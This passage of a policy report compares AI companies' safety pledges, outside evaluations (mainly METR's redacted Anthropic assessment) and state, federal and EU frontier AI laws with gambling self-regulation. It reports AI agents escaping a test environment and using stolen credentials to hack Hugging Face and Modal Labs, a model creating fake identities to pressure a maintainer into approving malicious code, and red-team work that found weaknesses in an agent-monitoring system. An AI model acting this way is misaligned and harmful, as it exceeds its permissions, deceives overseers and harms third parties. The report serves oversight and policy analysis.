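The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

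METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

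All of this concerns well-specified tasks of the kind that benchmarks measure, and new models have little room left to improve their scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. METR's range extends from well below that to well above it, so no outsider could have used this measurement to prove that Anthropic had or had not crossed the threshold.

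### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment opens by disclosing that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

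Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because a rival could save months by learning which methods had worked. Secrets can also leak from an evaluator. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

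But nobody outside Anthropic decided whether each redaction was necessary. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. That reliance matters more because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. Another group of experts might have reached a different estimate from the same data.

Outside assessments don't always need this much redaction. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Except where it noted otherwise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) relied on no important redacted information from any of the four companies. The November assessment probably needed more redactions because it was about how Anthropic makes progress, which its competitors most want to know.

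METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion. Many people would like to know this split, since it is one of the few numbers that could show how much a company devotes to its safety promises.

### The two versions of the August report

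METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated the claim, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one early indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about two than as below two.

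The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold, which readers most needed to know. However, someone independent read the private version within three months and could report the discrepancy.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It had responded similarly to the February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) accepted that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, such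 as its own tests.

METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the company had originally got wrong. However, the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

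### Who pays METR and who lets it in

The gambling industry funded the evaluator of the bookmakers' code. METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Its supporters include the British government's AI Security Institute, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing a company's goodwill, which a small consultancy could not.

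The companies do give METR free use of their models. Anthropic provided this for the November assessment, and METR used it mostly to analyse data. Free use has some value, but METR would find its access to the company much harder to replace. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to criticise a company harshly, even if nobody has threatened it.

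Job offers can also create conflicts of interest, because evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of experts. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Anthropic's rules for choosing evaluators address some of these problems. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two announced a business partnership in December 2025, so Accenture has more to lose from a damning report than METR does.

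### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

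OpenAI called the conduct of the three safety researchers it fired a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. An early Tech Times UK article, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), cited reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or connect them to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

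The three published a letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had read an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

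They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They feared that the company might use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and cited their handling of information, but little else is certain. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something he shouldn't. The reason Wang says she was given is unrelated to METR, which makes a single motive for all three dismissals less likely. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, and it hasn't publicly shown evidence of what anyone did wrong. It may have good reasons not to, such as the employees' privacy or a possible lawsuit.

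On 22 October, after the dismissals, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. It is only slightly reassuring that METR was still publishing about OpenAI, because the results concerned the system as it stood on or before 21 July, well before the dismissals.

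### Why insiders matter, and what protects them

The researchers who visited Melbourne's pubs unannounced could sit near the gambling machines without anyone's permission, but outsiders can't observe a training run that way. If a company rushes a safety test or overrules the team that ran it, its employees will know first, and outsiders may never know unless one of them speaks. For example, an employee reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week.

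Invited evaluators also depend on employees. METR's fifteen interviews at Anthropic were useful only if the people it spoke to were candid. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the three former employees feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, an evaluator could learn less than before from the same access and the same number of interviews.

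Companies need to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, because passing on details of a security flaw can cause damage whatever the motive. The problem is easier to manage if the company and the evaluator agree in writing on what staff may share, so that employees know in advance whether a conversation is allowed.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees. Frontier developers may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause for their belief and report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also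 provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

METR is not on that list of recipients, so this part of the law doesn't protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator, even one the company invited in. Engineers who don't work on safety may not qualify for protection at all. The three OpenAI researchers say they were mostly doing their ordinary jobs, not reporting a danger or a violation, so the Act might not protect them even if everything they say is true.

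The Act does help with broken promises. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and breaking a voluntary commitment usually isn't against the law. But the Act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so it should protect an employee who tells the attorney general that a company has ignored its framework. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was broader, covering contractors and reports to Congress.

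### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | What the checker can see | Who can refuse | What it mostly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Everything, if the company looks | The company, by not looking or not publishing | Models and the company's compliance with its policy |
| Invited evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, at any stage | Models, safeguards and the company's written arguments |
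| Government institute | The model, and some of the developer's safeguards | The company, unless a law requires access | The model |
| Licensed auditor (proposed) | Records, staff and systems that the law specifies | Nobody, if the law makes audits compulsory | The company's conduct, and models where the standard covers them |

A company can assess itself cheaply and with better access than any outsider, and it can do so honestly, as when Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had been late. But it can also miss mistakes that favour it. The survey answer missing from the February report was a small omission, and METR found it only because it saw more than the public did.

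Invited evaluators may test a model before its release, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. They may also try to get past a company's monitoring system, which is closer to the test purchases in British betting shops because it shows whether a safeguard works when someone challenges it. In March a METR employee spent three weeks on such an exercise at Anthropic and found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

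A government institute has less reason to worry about being invited back, since a company that shuts out its own government's experts may face political consequences. It can also discover behaviour that no policy document would reveal. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The test revealed something important about the model, but it can't show whether Anthropic followed its own procedures when deciding to release it.

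Checks of whether a company follows its own policy are the rarest kind. Most of METR's published work on Anthropic in 2026 assessed a model, a safeguard or one section of a report. An evaluator can confirm that a report's argument is sound without learning whether the company ran every test on time, shared the full text with staff as promised, or kept the logs its policy requires. The royal commission exposed Crown's breach by checking the casino's records against its code.

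### Proposals for real audits

By October 2026 Anthropic and other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because of the "or", a company could keep this pledge by working only with evaluators, who may examine just one danger in one model. It would not need an auditor in the ordinary sense, who compares a company's records with what it has told the public.

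Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and many co-authors proposed something closer to the second in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. They want outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against agreed standards. They also set out four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. A scale like this would let readers see how much an audit could have missed, which they can't learn from the word "independent" alone.

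An older proposal would give auditors legal backing. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2023 that government should license private regulators and require each AI company to hire one of its choice. Government would set the results it wanted, check whether the private regulators achieved them, and withdraw the licences of those that didn't.

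If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, they could pick the most lenient firm, and firms that depend on their fees would have a reason to be lenient. eCOGRA, which checked online casinos, had a similar weakness because companies in that market had founded it. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, or by paying them from a compulsory levy like the one that replaced British gambling companies' donations. METR avoids the problem by taking no fees, but donors would have to give much more to fund regular audits of every frontier developer, and they could stop giving at any time.

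Auditors would also need commitments specific enough to check. With full access to Anthropic's records, they could establish whether at least 200 employees had received the complete Risk Report, or whether the company had logged all its critical AI development. They could hardly check the same policy's statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", because the company could consider a pause briefly, carry on, and still have kept its word.

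## Turning AI pledges into law

California has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will have nearly the same rule from January 2027. The European Union has required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Congress has debated several bills but has not passed one. The state laws make companies' promises legally binding, but they mostly let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

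### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

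The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, and the dangers of models it uses only internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what a company must do when a model crosses one. A developer could comply even if it set its thresholds very high, as long as it described them clearly. Victoria's law similarly gave legal force to a code that the Crown casino had written.

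The legislature openly built on voluntary practice. It noted in the law's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough.

A company can also change its framework if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one the state doesn't enforce.

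SB 53 is stricter about disclosure. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. This would settle most disputes like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card. Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. They can redact trade secrets from published documents but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

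The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish reports and disclose incidents.

The law also does not require independent checks that a company follows its framework. An earlier version of the bill called for annual independent audits, according to LegiPlex's summary, but the final text leaves them out. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

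*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a reasonable case for starting this way. It argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to settle on good rules now, but that waiting is also dangerous. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and that evidence can inform later laws. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to check what companies tell it. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

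### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, said this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have done so.

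In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's defence that the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. But it said it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence, and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

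OpenAI's position is better than Crown's was over "long periods", because OpenAI published its interpretation when it released the model. Still, a company that can interpret its threshold on the day a model reaches it keeps much of the freedom it had before the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and not lie about it.

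Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a more serious incident that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody is killed or injured. Property damage generally counts only above $1 billion. If a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

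### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature first passed a more demanding bill in June 2025. It would have set a legal safety standard, although a vague one, by forbidding large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December only after the legislature agreed to amend it.

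New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act no longer bans unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to carry out the law. With this power, which California lacks, New York may be able to demand more detailed frameworks without passing another act. Developers will also have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later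 ones.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts more of the standard in the law itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The company behind such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not the company has signed any voluntary commitment.

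The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show this by other means and can expect more questions. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory still writes its own framework and sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

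OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta declined, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Refusing to sign therefore gained these companies much less than refusing a purely voluntary code would have.

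Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

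The larger difference is in what a regulator can object to. If a developer sets a dangerously high threshold and follows it faithfully, California's attorney general has little basis to act under SB 53, but the Commission could object that the developer has not mitigated the risk enough. It would need the expertise and political will to do so, particularly against an American company backed by its government.

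### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees on 23 July.

Like SB 53, the bill would make developers follow their published frameworks. But a new Commerce Department official would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for what a framework contains, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). An independent auditor would check each large developer's compliance every year. The bill also counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

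The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

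This standard is real but very flexible. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and its developer expects it to speed up drug research enough to save 100 lives. The expected loss is ten lives, so the model passes. A verifier who halved the expected benefit would still have to pass it. Developers tend to expect enormous benefits from their models, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

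The bill deals more cleverly with lenient verifiers. The government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. A verifier would therefore risk its licence by being too lenient with the company that chose and paid it.

| | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who checks | Largest fine |
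|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | The attorney general, usually after something goes wrong | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The developer, subject to state rules on implementation | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | The developer, but the Commission can object | The Commission's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
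| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers, using the bill's test | Annual auditors and the verifiers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

Britain used to require gambling companies to contribute an unspecified sum, but replaced this duty with a levy at fixed rates. Parliament could set these rates because a percentage of revenue is easy to understand. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how dangerous an AI model is, which is the best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks for now.

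### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill too would require outside evaluators to examine developers for catastrophic risk. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the government could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe enough. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

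The sharpest disagreement is over how to stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could then challenge the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

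Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

Anthropic had some reason to worry about officials with too much power. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being named a supply-chain risk, after it sought limits on military uses of its models. A government that can suspend a model in an afternoon can do so to punish a company it dislikes. But the FRONTIER Act has time limits, a hearing at which the government must justify its order, and review by the courts. The Act's approach seems better when the danger is mass death, because a wrong order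 costs the company weeks of revenue, while waiting weeks for a court to approve a justified order leaves everyone else at risk.

Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for company security, for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

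### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November, Dario Amodei outlined stronger legislation than the leaked draft from his company, Anthropic. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. This wait would put into law a limited version of the pause that Anthropic had stopped promising.

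Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is fair in general, given how closely British regulators followed the gambling trade's own codes. A rich company can also afford resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor.

But the charge fits the October draft better than the November proposal. The draft would have protected developers from both state laws and federal orders. A compulsory wait would hurt the leading developer most, because its rivals could use those two or three months to catch up. The strength of the charge would also depend on which companies the law covered. The FRONTIER Act's stricter tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would not apply to start-ups.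 If Amodei's rules had similar limits, it would be hard to argue that they were meant to keep small competitors out.

### Whether Congress should override the states

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, released in June, would have overridden these laws for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Both bills would leave states free to protect children and regulate many other uses of AI. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

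Developers sell the same models everywhere, so a single national rule makes sense if it is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. But the FRONTIER Act would give existing large developers up to a year to publish a framework that meets the federal rules. If the ban on state rules took effect immediately, Americans could spend much of that year without an enforceable framework.

Disagreement over federal AI law crosses party lines. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety advocates mostly worry about giving up state laws for weak federal ones. Their argument is strongest against Anthropic's draft, which includes no power to write new rules, so the government would need another act of Congress every time the technology outgrew the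 law.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company's promise can also bind it through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements that would matter to a consumer's decisions. It has long used this power against companies, including Facebook, that broke their privacy policies, even where no law had required them to make the promises.

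On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency also planned to question executives and send demands to outside AI organisations. The FTC can investigate a company without being invited, which METR cannot. The investigation may still end without a case.

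The states have moved faster. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices among other things and seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* describes an allegation that the company gave safety 1 to 2 per cent of its computing power instead of the 20 per cent it had promised. That pledge, made in July 2023, covered 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years, so a small share of today's much larger total would not by itself prove a breach.

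California sued OpenAI in mid-November, after an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance. Nuisance law may suit this kind of danger better than consumer law, because the people a runaway model hurts may never have bought anything from its developer or read its safety policy. It is hard to argue that a false promise misled them as customers.

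### Whether legal risk makes companies promise less

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise but not for keeping quiet, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. They will be most wary of exact promises, which are the easiest for outsiders to check. A prosecutor can check a promise of "20 per cent" against a company's records, but could do very little with a promise to consider a pause.

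The evidence that this is already happening is thin. Anthropic dropped its pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as its main reason, and the law would have let it keep the pause in a voluntary document. The FTC's demands came eight months later, so they can't explain the change. Anthropic has also set some fairly exact goals since February, though it labelled them "not hard commitments". That label may reflect legal caution, or it may just be accurate.

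SB 53 limits the problem by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects, and its good-faith exception protects a company that makes an honest mistake. But a developer can still address those subjects in hedged language. Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would help more, because a company could not escape a duty by leaving it out of its own policy. Until a law sets such requirements, a developer that promises more will be easier to sue than a rival with lower standards and vaguer wording.

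## How well the predictions fit, and where the comparison breaks

The AI cases support four of the eight predictions drawn from gambling and contradict one. The other three are untested, because too little time has passed or outsiders lack the figures.

| Prediction | Mark | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Promises follow the threat of legislation | Borne out | Seven developers signed at the White House in 2023 while officials were drafting an executive order |
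| 2. Companies keep promises to publish, and tend to break costly promises to step in | Borne out | The four highest-scoring developers all published frameworks, and all four weakened or dropped pledges to pause |
| 3. Promises catch little of what companies already do | Borne out | The White House pledges covered none of the signatories' existing models |
| 4. The industry pays for the checks, or the checks test paperwork | Contradicted | METR takes no money from AI companies and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic |
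| 5. Some companies leave the cost to others | Untested | Outsiders have no comparable figures for what each developer spends on safety |
| 6. Laws that cut into revenue come late | Untested | The prediction allows five years from the first pledges, and little more than three have passed |
| 7. Legal duties achieve little where nobody inspects conduct | Untested | California's law is less than a year old, and the first alleged breach is unproven |
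| 8. Companies keep exact promises more often | Borne out, but only for the leaders | Developers of the most capable models mostly met the Seoul deadline, while several other signatories were still without a framework ten months later |

Four out of eight is modest support for predictions written with hindsight. The first prediction provides the least support, because almost any promise made since 2023 would have fitted it.

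The second prediction fits in an unexpected way. Crown left its promise in place and ignored it, whereas AI developers have mostly rewritten theirs before the promises could restrict them. Rewriting a promise is more honest than ignoring it, but it protects the public no better. Developers have also sometimes held back, to their own significant disadvantage, when no promise or law required it, as Anthropic did with its training delay in November 2026. The gambling cases include very few examples of such restraint. If such delays become regular, the prediction will be right about the promises but too pessimistic about how the companies behave.

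The fourth prediction failed because it assumed companies would influence their evaluators with money. Anthropic's influence over METR came from controlling access and redactions.

The sixth prediction has become harder to disprove, because any new strict American law will come after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The European Commission could still disprove it by using its powers under the 2024 AI Act to restrict a major model before mid-2028.

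### Harm that nobody can count

The Gambling Commission publishes official gambling statistics every year and now has three years of comparable survey data. SBC News' *GSGB for 2025 revealed* (2026) reports that 2.4 per cent of British adults scored in the problem gambling range in 2025, down from 2.7 per cent in 2024, while the share at moderate risk rose from 3.1 to 3.5 per cent. Changes this small may mean nothing, but with enough years of data a government can see when its policies aren't working.

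No such data can exist for AI catastrophes. Suppose a careless industry has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one has a 1 in 500 chance. The careless industry would still have an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 98 per cent for the careful one. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that developers' promises were working.

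Near misses can fill part of the gap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The lawmakers behind three state laws called such incidents "a warning shot to us all" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But the public learns of a near miss only if somebody notices and discloses it, and a run of small accidents may be a poor guide to the chance of a very large one.

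Gambling harm is not always reversible either. UK Parliament's *Time to act to reduce gambling related harm says Lords report* reports that, on average, one problem gambler a day dies by suicide in Britain. A government that acts fifteen years late cannot help those people, but it can still protect later customers. The gambling record therefore understates the danger of delay for AI, because its usual sequence of weak code, scandal and stricter law works only if society can recover from the scandal.

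### What regulators can take away, and what they can test

Victoria's regulator could threaten Crown's licence, while American AI developers need no licence to train or sell a model. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the US government can still restrict models and Victoria let Crown keep operating even after an inquiry found it unfit to hold its licence. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that export controls suspended two Anthropic models for weeks and that officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

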